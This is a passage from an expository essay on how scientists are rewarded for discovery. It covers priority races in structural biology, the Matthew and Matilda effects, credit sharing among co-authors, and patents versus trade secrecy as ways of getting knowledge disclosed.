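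Merton thought the norm and the reward worked together. He wrote that the incentive of recognition reinforces the pressure to communicate findings, because recognition depends on publication. But the people who expect scientists to share can be different from those competing for credit. In Heesen's model the total credit is fixed, so a scientist benefits when a rival makes the mistake of hiding a result. Researchers on neighbouring problems lose, because they have to wait longer for something they could use. Heesen thinks the expectation that scientists should share comes from them.

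Historians and sociologists can test the two accounts by looking at who complains most about secrecy. If sharing is a contract between competitors, as Strevens argues, the strongest complaints should come from direct rivals who shared their own work. If Heesen is right, they should come from scientists working on related problems. The 73 per cent of geneticists who said that withholding slowed their field could have belonged to either group.

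In a review of *Scientific Collaboration and Collaborative Knowledge*, which includes Strevens's chapter, Magnus (2018) warns that formal models show how science could work under their assumptions, but not necessarily how it does work. On the available evidence, credit probably explains most sharing of results that are good enough for a paper. The geneticists who withheld findings mostly did so to protect future papers, so they were responding to credit too. Neither account applies easily to researchers whose employers want profits. Bright and Heesen (2023), in *To be Scientific is to be Communist*, argue that commercial research is distinct from academic research and often a worse source of knowledge.

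The norm matters more for data, materials and advice, which bring little credit, and scientists follow it less reliably there. Funders can help by penalizing scientists who don't follow it. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began requiring grant applicants to include a plan for sharing their data, and according to Harvard Medical School, a follow-up study led by Campbell found that this had made a difference. Nine in ten geneticists already said that sharing was right, and the requirement gives those who want grants a selfish reason to promise to do it.

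## How much is being first worth, and what does the race cost?

Most economic theory, including Heesen's model, treats each discovery as a contest in which the winner takes all the credit. Until recently, hardly anyone had measured what the losers get, partly because losers are hard to find. A team that sees its result in someone else's paper may drop the project, leaving no second paper to count.

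### Finding the losers

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, got round this problem by studying structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Most grow a protein into crystals, fire X-rays at them and fit a model to the resulting pattern. Journals require them to upload the finished structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive hides each structure until the paper comes out, or for a year if none does, so even a team that never publishes leaves a dated record.

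Hill and Stein counted a race whenever two teams had uploaded structures of the same protein, or a very similar one, before either structure became public. The team whose structure came out first won. Neither team could have copied the other's finished structure, and the loser would probably have been first if the winner hadn't existed. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 per cent of all projects.

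In one race, a team at Leiden University collected its X-ray data in February 2012, seven months before its rivals at the University of California, Irvine. But Irvine uploaded its structure in March 2013, a week before Leiden, and it came out two months before Leiden's. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and got 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and got 39.

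### What second place pays

Those two papers are fairly typical. The losers' figures below allow for differences between the teams.

| | Winners | Losers |
|---|---|---|
| Published at all | 88% | 85% |
| Published in a top-ten journal | 32% | 26% |
| Citations in five years | 29 | 23 |
| Among the most-cited tenth of papers | 15% | 11% |

The losers got 21 per cent fewer citations than the winners, or about 44 per cent of the total for the two papers. That is a real penalty, but far from winner-take-all. Winners were somewhat more likely to come from a top-fifty university, so some of the gap might reflect differences between the teams rather than who finished first. But adjusting for the teams' records made little difference, and the upload dates show that most of these races were close.

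Most of the citation penalty comes from losing papers appearing in less prestigious journals. When both papers appeared in ranked journals, the loser got 16 per cent fewer citations, but the gap shrank to 4 per cent after Hill and Stein adjusted for the journal. Leading journals seem to accept a beaten paper only if it is already well advanced. In journals like *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, 90 per cent of the losing papers were already under review when the rival structure came out. Losers less than a month behind suffered no citation penalty, while those about eight months behind got half as many citations. The delay may not explain all of this gap, because some of the slow teams may have had weaker papers.

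Being first doesn't guarantee the larger share of citations either. In races between labs of similar standing, the winner got about 55 per cent. A high-reputation lab that beat a low-reputation one got 65 per cent, but a low-reputation lab that beat a high-reputation one got only 46 per cent. This looks like the Matthew effect, the tendency for eminent researchers to receive more credit for comparable work.

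Losing also seems to affect careers. Over the next five years, scientists on losing teams got 20 per cent fewer citations to their other work. The gap was 34 per cent for novices and 16 per cent for veterans. Novices who lost were 12 per cent less likely to publish anything further in the life sciences, but losing scientists as a whole showed no statistically significant fall in the number of papers they published. The citation averages appear to include people who stopped publishing, which would explain part of the gap. After ten years the effects were smaller and too imprecisely estimated to support firm conclusions.

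Teams that lost earlier, after collecting X-ray data but before uploading a structure, had more room to adapt. They took 1.4 years longer to finish than the late losers. They tended to include more structures in their papers and write more about what the protein does, and they were more likely to use a technique that builds on a known structure. Even so, their citation gap was 28 per cent.

The university researcher who discovered the heat-resistant metal would lose £12,000 in expected credit by waiting a year only if second place earned nothing. If second place earns 21 per cent less than first, she would lose about £2,500, which gives her a much weaker reason to publish promptly.

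### What scientists fear

Hill and Stein also asked structural biologists to imagine they had just finished a very promising project. The 822 who replied put the chance of losing a race before publication at 27 per cent, but the archive suggests it is about 3 per cent. The respondents expected a loser to get 59 per cent fewer citations than the winner.

The imaginary project was aimed at *Science*, so it was better than most. Among comparable races in the archive, the chance of losing was 8 per cent and the citation penalty was about 14 per cent, so the respondents were still much too pessimistic. Some may have been thinking of looser overlap that the archive can't detect. Only 9 per cent of those contacted replied, and worried scientists may have been more willing to reply. In Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025), Hill says that scientists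 think the costs are "catastrophic when they're probably not".

Exaggerated fears matter because scientists act on the penalty they expect. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, model a scientist who has to decide when to stop work and publish. Extra time improves the work, though by less and less, and gives an unseen rival longer to get there first. If we ignore her impatience, her expected credit is

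P × Q × [πW + (1 − π)L],

where P is the project's potential, Q is the quality she achieves, π is her chance of being first, and W and L are the shares of credit for first and second place. More time raises Q but lowers π.

Suppose a scientist would earn 100 points for perfect work on a protein (these figures are invented). She can reach 80 per cent of full quality in six months or 90 per cent in twelve. If she has a rival, her chance of being first is 70 per cent if she publishes at six months and 40 per cent at twelve.

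| | Expected credit if she stops at six months | Expected credit if she stops at twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 80 | 90 |
| Rival, and second place pays 21% less | 75 | 79 |
| Rival, and second place pays 59% less | 66 | 58 |

With these numbers, a scientist who knew the measured penalty would take the full year, while one who believed the survey answers would rush, so an exaggerated fear of the penalty could be enough to make the work worse.

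### Worse work on better questions

In Hill and Stein's model, scientists also choose how much to invest in getting a project started. They invest more in promising projects, so those projects attract more rivals. This competition gives everyone working on them more reason to hurry, so the most promising projects should be done least carefully.

To test this, Hill and Stein estimated each protein's potential by predicting how often other researchers would cite its structure. They used only facts known beforehand, such as the protein's species and how many papers already discussed it. They judged each structure's quality by combining three measures that the archive calculates or checks itself, including how much detail the X-ray data show. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

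The more promising proteins were about 60 per cent more likely to be in a race (roughly 10 per cent against 6 per cent). Scientists finished their structures about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took 1.8 years, and the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. The timing figure is less reliable than the others because it starts when a team collects its X-ray data and so leaves out growing the crystals, which can be the longest step.

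The quality gap might exist because promising proteins are harder to solve. Allowing for molecular size reduced the gap by only a tenth, but size isn't the only source of difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job was to map many different proteins and make later structures easier to solve. These groups published papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for other scientists, so they had less reason to care about priority.

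The structural-genomics groups finished all their projects faster, probably because they often skipped writing a paper, so average speed is a poor basis for comparison. It is more useful to compare how each group's work changed as proteins became more promising. The structural-genomics groups spent slightly longer on the more promising proteins, while other scientists spent less time on them. Quality fell in both groups as proteins became more promising, by about 0.3 standard deviations for structural genomics and 0.65 for everyone else. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, about 0.4, to competition.

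I find that estimate more convincing than the original 0.7, because any hidden difficulty of promising proteins should affect both groups. The new estimate could be too low if the structural-genomics groups cared somewhat about priority. It could also be wrong in either direction, since those groups worked on simpler and less studied proteins.

### Paying to do it again

Whether rushing is wasteful depends on how easily others can improve the work. In 1960 the ornithologist Charles Sibley published a survey of egg proteins from more than 700 bird species. If he had rushed out half of it, another researcher could have added the remaining species without repeating anything. But improving a blurred protein structure usually means growing new crystals and starting again.

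A rough structure may be enough to understand what a protein does, but about 35 per cent of the structures from ordinary labs fall short of a proposed standard of detail for designing drugs. Later teams improve many of them, closing about three-quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing, but the first improvement takes 3.1 years on average. Getting a structure a few months early is therefore worth the loss of detail for some users, but not for a drug designer.

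Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on these repeats since 1971, assuming a cost of about $120,000 per structure. Other assumptions about the cost per structure widen the range to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. Hill and Stein consider their estimate conservative because it leaves out the cost of delay. But it seems too high for the cost of racing alone, because scientists would have re-solved some proteins anyway as equipment improved, and the largest figures count every repeated structure, whether or not it was better than the first.

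### What the race is good for

Competition for priority encourages effort and gets results out sooner. Philosophers have suggested that it also stops everybody from trying the same approach. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) argued that if every scientist picks the approach that looks better, nobody tries the alternative, even though it might work when the favourite fails. But a scientist who wants credit has a reason to try the alternative.

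Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten chemists all use an approach with a 60 per cent chance of success, so each has a 6 per cent chance of the credit. One of them could switch to an approach that nobody else is using, but it has only a 15 per cent chance of success. If the other nine still have a 59 per cent chance, and each approach is equally likely to finish first when both work, switching raises her chance of the credit to about 11 per cent. A chemist who switches only to improve her own chances therefore also raises the chance that somebody solves the problem, from 60 to 65 per cent.

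Strevens extended this argument to the priority rule. Since a second discovery of the same thing adds little, society should reward the first and discourage people from joining projects that will probably not finish first. Hill and Stein's results weaken the argument somewhat, because a runner-up who gets 44 per cent of the citations has less reason to leave a crowded approach.

The models also assume that scientists know how likely each approach is to work and how many others are using it. On a project page called *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon argue that slightly weakening two key assumptions leads to very different behaviour. Structural biologists evidently don't know what their rivals are doing, since they thought they were several times more likely to lose a race than they really were.

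Romero (2017) objects in *Novelty vs. Replicability* that Kitcher and Strevens assume published findings will hold up when others repeat them. Yet the priority rule discourages scientists from checking, because repeating a study earns little credit. Scientists did redo important structures in the protein archive, but this is only a partial exception because they could offer visibly better ones.

Self-interest can also limit crowding without producing the best possible result. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) gives the example of three experts deciding whether to try to decipher an ancient inscription. Bob is half as productive as Alice, and Carol is slightly less productive than Bob. After subtracting the costs of taking part, Alice can expect a gain of 6 and Bob a gain of 1. Carol would lose about 0.8 by joining, so she stays out.

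Letting people publish partial results can change who takes part. Someone who would have stayed until the end if only the full solution counted may leave once the easy steps are done. If that person was important to the later steps, their departure can delay the solution. Heesen's model leaves out this possibility because nobody in it gives up.

### Beyond proteins

Races to publish first are unusually easy to study in structural biology because each protein has more or less one correct structure. Two economists who study the same minimum wage may use different data and methods, so the second paper can still be new, and the penalty for coming second is probably smaller. In pure mathematics the penalty could be larger, because a second proof adds less reassurance than a second experiment.

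Hill and Stein tested the effect of racing on quality more widely by asking scientists about imaginary projects. Structural biologists who read that a rival was likely said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for those who read that a rival was unlikely. The group expecting a rival also scored 3.4 per cent lower on planned checks. Among the 8,237 scientists who replied across all fields, competition made them plan to finish sooner in every field and to check less in nearly every one. The survey measured intentions, and fewer than one in ten of the people contacted replied. But the scenarios were assigned at random, so the differences cannot be explained by competitive projects being harder.

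Structural biologists expected more rivals on promising projects, and this link was much stronger than in other fields, perhaps because everyone can see which important proteins remain unsolved. Rushing under competition is probably common, but the tendency for the most important work to be the worst done may therefore be weaker outside structural biology.

### Protecting the runner-up

Some journals have tried to reduce the penalty for publishing second through scoop protection, a promise not to reject a paper just because a rival published a similar one shortly before. The editors of *eLife* said in 2017 that they would not penalise a manuscript if a similar paper had appeared "a few weeks or months earlier". In 2018, *PLOS Biology* adopted a formal policy of considering papers that confirm or extend a recently published study.

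Neither of Hill and Stein's studies tests whether these policies make scientists slow down. Their results suggest that journals are the right place to intervene, since journal placement accounts for most of the citation penalty. But protection at a middling journal does little for a scientist who hoped to publish in *Science*, and it can't reassure scientists who don't know about it or don't trust it. One publisher would share its data with Hill and Stein only if it stayed anonymous, because it worried about public evidence that it published scooped papers. Protection could also go too far, because scientists would lose much of their reason to disclose quickly if coming second brought the same rewards as coming first.

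In the past, when a team of structural biologists announced that it had crystallised a protein, other teams usually let it work out the structure without competing. Hill and Stein think this made sense because growing crystals depends largely on luck, so it helps to have several teams trying, whereas working out the structure mostly takes time and care. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer, and structural biologists now keep quiet about what they are working on.

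## Why does credit go mostly to those who already have it?

When a little-known laboratory beats a famous one to a protein structure, the famous one still tends to get more citations. Merton named this pattern in *The Matthew Effect in Science* in 1968, after a verse in St Matthew's Gospel in which those who already have something are given abundance and the others lose what little they have.

Merton relied mainly on interviews that the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman had conducted with Nobel laureates. The laureates repeatedly told her that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little. Merton found this believable partly because they were describing an injustice that benefited them. One physicist had been irritated as a young man when famous colleagues got the credit for things he had also worked out, and he now suspected that he was getting credit for other people's ideas.

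The laureates mostly described how the more famous scientist gets too much credit when scientists write a paper together or make the same discovery separately, because readers remember the name they know. Some laureates tried to correct this by leaving their names off joint papers or putting them last, but one admitted that people would "credit me anyway".

Merton's second mechanism is that scientists, who can't read everything, pay more attention to work by people they have heard of. One study he cites estimated that at most 1 per cent of psychologists would look at a typical report in a leading journal within a couple of months of publication. Authors' names influenced between 15 and 23 per cent of readers' choices. Merton also tells of a British committee that rejected a paper by Lord Rayleigh when his name was missing from it, then found merit in it after learning that he had written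 it.

### Better work or a better-known name?

Eminent scientists may get more credit because they do better work. They also attract money and good students, which could improve their later work. Merton reports that six American universities trained 22 per cent of the country's PhDs in the physical and biological sciences, but 69 per cent of those who went on to win Nobel prizes. These universities may have chosen the best students, taught them better or given them the advantage of a famous name. To separate these explanations, researchers need cases in which a scientist's standing changes but the work doesn't.

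*Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012) examines whether scientists' earlier papers are cited more after they are appointed to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American foundation that gives leading biologists prestige and large research budgets. The money may improve a scientist's later papers, but it can't improve those already in print. If citations to an old paper rise after the appointment, readers have probably changed how they see it.

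They followed 424 Hughes investigators and compared them with 2,375 winners of early-career prizes. They matched 3,636 of the investigators' earlier papers, about half the total, with papers by prizewinners. The two papers in each pair had appeared in the same journal in the same year and had collected citations at almost the same rate until the investigator was appointed.

Afterwards the investigators' papers were cited only slightly more than their matches, and most of the gain went to papers published the year before the appointment. Those papers got about 92 citations over the next ten years, compared with 68 for their matches. Older papers gained little or nothing. The gain was about twice as large in less prestigious journals and also larger for papers on new topics, so readers seem to rely more on an author's standing when the work is hard to judge. Younger and less eminent investigators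 also gained more.

There are two reasons for caution. The matching is weakest for the papers that gained most, because a paper published the year before has little citation history to match. The comparison group had also won prizes, so the study measures only the effect of going from respected to very respected. An unknown scientist may be at a much greater disadvantage.

In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied what happens after a lucky start, using a Dutch programme that has given €2.4 billion to 3,660 researchers since 2000. Its panels score applicants for early-career grants and fund everyone above a cut-off. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off are about equally good, so which side they fall on is largely luck.

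| | Just above the line | Just below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 28% | 19% |

Over eight years the narrow winners also collected about €180,000 more in later grants, excluding the first one. They did not publish more or get more citations than the narrow losers, so better research doesn't seem to explain the gap. It arose partly because some of the losers stopped applying. If the losers had applied as often as the winners, and succeeded at the rate of those who did apply, about 15 per cent of them would have won a mid-career grant, closing roughly a third of the gap. The rest could have arisen because reviewers were impressed by the first grant, or because winners had more time to write a good proposal.

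A later study, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, repeated the comparison with data from six funders and found a much smaller effect. Among applicants near the funding cutoff, 20 per cent of those who got an early grant later won another, against 18 per cent of those who missed out, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all applicants, early winners were more likely to apply again, but there was no consistent sign that reviewers scored them higher. Zuckerman's laureates blamed the people who give out credit, but much of the gap in funding seems to come from people not applying again. The data covered only applications to the same funder, so some of those who seemed to give up may have applied elsewhere.

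The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, accidentally repeated Lord Rayleigh's experience many times. It announces each new proposal by email, and between 2000 and 2003 its busy clerks sometimes replaced authors' names with "et al." Simcoe and Waguespack (2009), in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, compared what happened when the emails omitted the name of a working group chair, whose role is rather like a journal editor's, with what happened when they omitted a less prominent author's name.

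The sample included 3,719 proposals that individuals had submitted on their own initiative, only about 7 per cent of which eventually succeeded. When the email showed the chair's name, a proposal with a chair among its authors was 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than one without. Hiding the name removed 6.6 points of this advantage, after allowing for the effect of hiding an ordinary author's name. So about two-thirds of the chairs' advantage came from the name in the email, even though anyone could see all the authors by opening the proposal. The published version, *Status, Quality, and Attention*, puts the share at up to three-quarters.

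Both figures are imprecise, because the clerks had hidden a chair's name on only 127 of these proposals. But the pattern fits Merton's idea about attention, because proposals with a visible chair came up on more of the organisation's email lists. Names made no difference to another 1,326 proposals, most of which the working groups had more or less commissioned and would have read anyway.

Most chairs had both high status and a good record, so Simcoe and Waguespack could not separate the effects of the two. They also checked whether the organisation held chairs' proposals to a lower standard. If it did, the chairs' successful proposals should have been worse than other people's, and later patents should have cited them less. They found no such difference in patent citations, and tentatively concluded that readers were using names as a reasonable guide to quality.

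### Could the extra credit be fair?

Strevens (2006), in *The Role of the Matthew Effect in Science*, argues that the effect allocates credit fairly, although even the scientists who benefit from it think otherwise. His account of the priority rule, which treats rewards as fair when they match a discovery's benefit to society, suggests one way to defend this view. A famous scientist's finding reaches more readers, who may also trust it sooner, so it could do more good than the same finding from an unknown scientist.

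Merton had already argued that the effect harmed young scientists' careers but helped everybody else find important work. He added that famous scientists often hold back papers that fall below their own standards, so their names are some guide to a paper's quality.

This is a better reason to choose what to read by the author's name than to give that author more credit. A famous scientist's finding reaches more people because of how they choose what to read, and she may have done no more to discover it than an unknown scientist did.

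In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, Rubin and Schneider make a related objection to Strevens's account of the priority rule. No central body decides who deserves credit for most discoveries. Each scientist credits whoever she first hears about, so the prestige goes to the person most scientists have heard of. In 1935 Grete Hermann found a flaw in John von Neumann's well-known proof about quantum mechanics, but hardly anyone noticed. John Bell found the same flaw independently in 1964 and became known for it. In Rubin and Schneider's model, well-connected scientists can gain credit this way even if they are no more able than others and nobody is prejudiced.

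Hermann had satisfied the priority rule by disclosing her finding first. Someone who thinks credit should follow benefit could still argue that Bell deserved it, because physicists learned of the flaw from him. But if credit goes to whoever is heard first, the rule gives obscure scientists much less reason to publish than it gives famous ones.

### The Matilda effect

Rossiter (1993), in *The Matthew Matilda Effect in Science*, criticised Merton for explaining how useful the misallocation of credit was instead of deploring it. She named the under-recognition of women scientists the Matilda effect, after the American suffragist Matilda Gage, who had described the problem in the nineteenth century. Nettie Stevens and E. B. Wilson both discovered in 1905 that chromosomes determine sex, but textbooks credited Wilson. Lise Meitner worked with Otto Hahn for decades and recognised that their results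 showed nuclear fission, yet Hahn alone received the Nobel prize for it.

Scientists could lose credit to a more famous colleague even for work they had published first under their own names. Ruth Hubbard had done independent work on the biochemistry of vision before she married George Wald, who worked on similar problems. After he won a Nobel Prize in 1967, people began attributing her earlier work to him.

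Rossiter chose cases in which women had lost credit, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happened, or to separate the effect of being a woman from that of being junior. Merton's own 1968 paper may be another example. He was its only listed author, though he acknowledged Zuckerman's interviews in it and returned to them in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*.

### What publishing pays a junior researcher

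Scientists divide the credit for joint work partly by the order of the authors' names. In some fields the person who did the most comes first, but in others readers can learn little from the order about who did what, as when mathematicians list themselves alphabetically or biologists put the head of the laboratory last. *The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (Handfield and Zollman, 2025) uses game theory to model how these customs arise and affect people's willingness to work together.

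Suppose a junior researcher has ideas that would earn her 70 points of credit if she published them alone, and a senior colleague has ideas that would earn him 30. Together they could write a paper worth 120. If the names are in alphabetical order and readers assume equal contributions, she gets 60, less than she would alone. If the order shows that she did more and readers give her 65 per cent of the credit, she gets 78 and he gets 42, so both gain. But if there is also a one-in-ten chance that readers will credit him with everything, her expected credit falls to about 70, and she has almost no reason to collaborate.

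Handfield and Zollman call a main contributor's reluctance to collaborate when names are listed alphabetically "main contributor resentment". In their model, customs that show who did the most work consistently lead to more successful collaborations. Customs that hide it can survive anyway, because whoever would lose most from a failed collaboration tends to give way. A laboratory head with many joint projects may therefore let junior colleagues be listed first. These results are theoretical. Researchers in the model publish separately when they can't agree, so disagreement leads to fewer joint discoveries but not to more secrecy.

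Secrecy becomes more attractive when the junior researcher can sell her finding instead of publishing it. The discoverer of the heat-resistant metal could expect credit worth £40,000 over her career. If half of it goes to a famous co-author, publishing is worth £20,000 to her, and a company could buy her silence for £25,000.

She might also wait. If she will have her own laboratory in a year and could then publish alone, waiting is worth £28,000, even allowing for a 30 per cent chance that a rival publishes first and leaves her with nothing. She should publish now only if she expects at least 70 per cent of the credit. In practice the head of her present laboratory would probably have a say, and might well publish without waiting for her.

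A famous co-author can also be worth having. One laureate told Zuckerman that if he left his name off a student's paper, perhaps nobody would read it, but if he put it on, the student wouldn't get enough credit. If adding the laureate's name doubles the total credit and the laureate gets half, the student gets as much credit as they would have alone.

Several laureates also thought that junior co-authors eventually get their due, because colleagues who see their later good work reconsider who was responsible for the earlier papers. That helps people who keep publishing, but a junior researcher who moves into proprietary research may never get this delayed credit, because few people outside the company will see her later work.

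## Does a patent buy the same disclosure as priority?

A researcher who joins a company may never publish another paper, but outsiders can still read about her inventions if the company patents them. A patent is a temporary right to stop other people from making, using or selling an invention. In return, the inventor has to publish how it works. American law asks for a description in "full, clear, concise and exact terms" that would let a skilled person make and use the invention. In 1974 the US Supreme Court described 17 years of exclusive use as the "high price" the government pays for this disclosure. (The term now runs for 20 years from the application.)

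Patents and the priority rule both reward disclosure, but anyone who reads a scientific paper can use the finding immediately, while using a patented invention usually requires the owner's permission until the patent expires.

### Letters that anyone could read

The word "patent" comes from *litterae patentes*, Latin for "open letters", documents announcing that a ruler had granted someone a privilege. David (1993), in *Intellectual Property Institutions and the Panda's Thumb*, points out that "open" described only the letter and had nothing to do with explaining an invention.

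Many early patents rewarded no new invention. England lagged behind much of the continent in the fourteenth century, and the Crown used patents to attract foreign craftsmen, including a Flemish weaver in 1331 and three clockmakers from Delft in 1368. It wanted them to practise their trades in England and train apprentices. But a master who trained apprentices was training future competitors, so the Crown offered him protection from them. David thinks this explains why later English patents lasted 14 years, long enough to train two generations of apprentices for seven years each.

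Some inventors bargained with their secrets. In 1421 the architect Filippo Brunelleschi told the government of Florence that he had designed a cheaper cargo ship, but that "he would open up what he is hiding" only if he got some privilege. Venice passed the first general patent law in 1474. It gave anyone who registered a new device ten years' protection, on the grounds that people would invent more if others could not copy their work and take away their "honor". Most historians think the law formalized what Venice was already doing, and officials issued very few patents under it before 1490. Tartaglia later taught in Venice, but the law covered only devices, so it could not protect a rule for solving equations.

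In 1623 the English Parliament abolished most royal monopolies but allowed patents of up to 14 years for the "first and true inventor" of a new manufacture. Someone who brought a foreign technique into use in England could count as its inventor.

The duty to file a written description, called a specification, came later. Histories traditionally date it to John Nasmith's patent of 1712, although Johnson, who has studied the specification's origins, says scholars debunked the simple version of this story long ago. Parliament made it a statutory duty only in 1852, but judges had given it a purpose by then. In the 1780 case *Liardet And Adams v Johnson And Another*, Lord Mansfield said the specification must "teach an artist, when your term is out, to make it". By "artist" he meant a craftsman.

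David compares the patent system to the panda's thumb, an enlarged wrist bone that happens to be good enough for stripping bamboo. Under early patents, a foreign weaver disclosed his craft by teaching it, and the patent protected him from competition by his pupils. Modern patents rely on a written document instead, and the inventor has little reason to make it clear enough to learn from.

### What to patent and what to hide

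An inventor who cares only about money will compare the expected profit from a patent with the expected profit from secrecy. The patent's expected profit is the yearly profit from being the only user, multiplied by the years of protection and by the chance that the patent keeps rivals out, minus legal costs. The expected profit from secrecy is the same yearly profit multiplied by the number of years the secret is likely to last.

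Suppose a firm makes turbine blades from a new heat-resistant alloy. It has discovered the alloy's recipe and also a sequence of furnace temperatures that prevents cracks. Each discovery is worth £1 million a year while rivals lack it. A patent would protect either for 17 years after it is granted, with a 60 per cent chance of keeping rivals out, and would cost £200,000. That makes £10 million. (The figures are invented, and the sums treat money in 15 years' time as worth the same as money now.)

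Any rival can buy a blade and analyse the metal, so the recipe would stay secret for about a year. But a finished blade doesn't reveal the furnace temperatures, which might stay secret for 20 years on average.

| | Expected profit with a patent | Expected profit with secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy recipe, visible in the product | £10 million | £1 million |
| Furnace temperatures, hidden in the factory | £10 million at most | £20 million |

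The firm should patent the recipe and keep the temperatures secret. With these numbers, secrecy is more profitable whenever a secret is likely to last more than ten years. A patent on the temperatures would probably be worth less than £10 million anyway, because the firm could not easily tell whether a rival was using them in its own factory.

This is a problem for the patent bargain, because inventors will tend to patent what rivals could soon have worked out and hide what they could not. A patent on the alloy may still be useful to society. It gives the firm a reason to develop the alloy, saves others the trouble of analysing it, and lets the firm show it to buyers without running into Arrow's disclosure paradox.

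Surveys of American manufacturers broadly fit this picture. Richard Levin and colleagues reported in 1987 that research managers rated secrecy above patents for protecting new processes, but below them for new products. In a later survey, published by Wesley Cohen and colleagues in 2000, firms rated secrecy above patents for both. These surveys recorded managers' opinions and did not measure how much useful knowledge the firms held back.

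### Does anybody learn from patents?

The legal scholar Benjamin Roin argued in 2005 that patents play "an insignificant role in promoting R&D spillovers", meaning benefits from research that go to people who did not pay for it. Critics like Roin say that much of what patents contain is available elsewhere, and that lawyers draft them to claim as much and reveal as little as possible. They also say that many engineers avoid reading patents, because courts are more likely to find that a firm infringed deliberately if it knew about the patent.

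Lisa Larrimore Ouellette replied with evidence that researchers in some fields, such as nanotechnology, do use patents as a source of technical knowledge. Jeanne Fromer shares some of the critics' doubts about patents as they are now written, but argues that the system's value depends on how fully and quickly patents disclose inventions, which is a reason to demand better descriptions.

Economists have looked for cases where access to patents changed but the right to exclude did not. Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021), in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, studied the American libraries that held full collections of patents before the internet. There were 20 in 1975, and by 1997 every state had at least one. They compared the areas around new patent libraries with areas around similar libraries that held other government documents.

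After a patent library opened, the number of patents filed by people within 15 miles rose by 8 to 20 per cent. The effect was much weaker more than 50 miles away. The increase was strongest in chemistry, where earlier surveys had found patents to be most informative. If librarians trained in patent searches had only made it easier to file an application, inventors in every field should have benefited. The additional patents also tended to use technical words that were new to the area but already in use elsewhere in the country, which suggests that local inventors were learning from other people's ideas. Furman and colleagues acknowledge that the weaker results outside chemistry give the critics some support.

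Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, studied a US law that made most patent applications public sooner. The United States had kept applications secret until it granted a patent, which took about three and a half years in 2000, and had never published those that failed. The law, which applied from November 2000, required most applications to be published 18 months after filing. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed the change, warning that it would harm inventors. As a compromise, Congress let applicants keep the old secrecy if they gave up patent protection abroad.

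The study compared 316,563 American patent applications with applications for the same inventions in Europe, which already published them after 18 months. After the change, later patents cited the American versions 14.7 per cent more often over ten years, relative to the European ones. Very similar patents became less alike, and applicants abandoned fewer applications, so inventors were probably duplicating each other's work less. Firms in the fields where publication sped up most also increased their research spending, with an additional 16 months of acceleration associated with a rise of about 4 per cent. Earlier publication therefore doesn't seem to have discouraged research.

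The European version was already public, however, so the study measures the effect of publishing an invention a second time, in another country. That may understate the value of the first publication. The study also can't establish how much inventors learned, because patent examiners and lawyers add citations too, and they may just have found the American documents more easily. But the effect was larger for inventions whose foreign version was in Japanese, as we would expect if people had trouble reading that version.

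During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered more than 11,000 patent applications into secrecy, on subjects from radar to synthetic materials. It lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945, so an application from 1940 could stay secret for years, but one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross (2022) used this difference in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* to estimate how secrecy affected later invention.

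Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940, after allowing for trends among similar patents. Government contractors showed no such difference, perhaps because they could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers. The gap came mostly from citing inventions filed three or four years later and then faded, so secrecy seems to have delayed further work without suppressing ideas permanently. The orders banned every kind of disclosure and also delayed the patent right, so the study shows that secrecy is harmful but not how much of the harm a patent document would have prevented.

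Roin's claim looks too strong for chemistry and probably for some other fields. But all three studies count patents or the citations between them, and patenting can rise without an equal rise in useful invention.

### What exclusion costs

With a watertight patent, the firm that tested the heat-resistant metal could charge each of the other nine firms almost all of the £30,000 it would save. After paying for the tests, the firm would make almost £200,000, whereas it would lose £70,000 if it kept the result secret.

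Suppose five small workshops could also save £10,000 each. If the firm has to charge everyone the same, it will prefer collecting nearly £270,000 from nine customers to collecting £140,000 from fourteen. The workshops go without, and £50,000 of savings is lost even though letting them use the metal would cost nothing. The loss could be much larger if one of them would have used the metal to discover something else.

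Such losses are hard to observe, because nobody records the research they decide not to do. The race to sequence the human genome was an unusually good test. A public project posted its gene sequences online within 24 hours, free for anyone to use. The company Celera sequenced some genes first and disclosed them in 2001 under restrictive terms. Anyone could look at the data, and academics could use it for non-commercial research, but nobody could pass it on, and developing a product required a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, although they knew the public project would release the same sequences by 2003.

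Celera had also applied for gene patents, but the protection that mattered here came from contracts. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Williams (2010) compared Celera's 1,682 genes with other genes sequenced in 2001. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the others. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests for 3 per cent of Celera's genes and 5.4 per cent of the rest.

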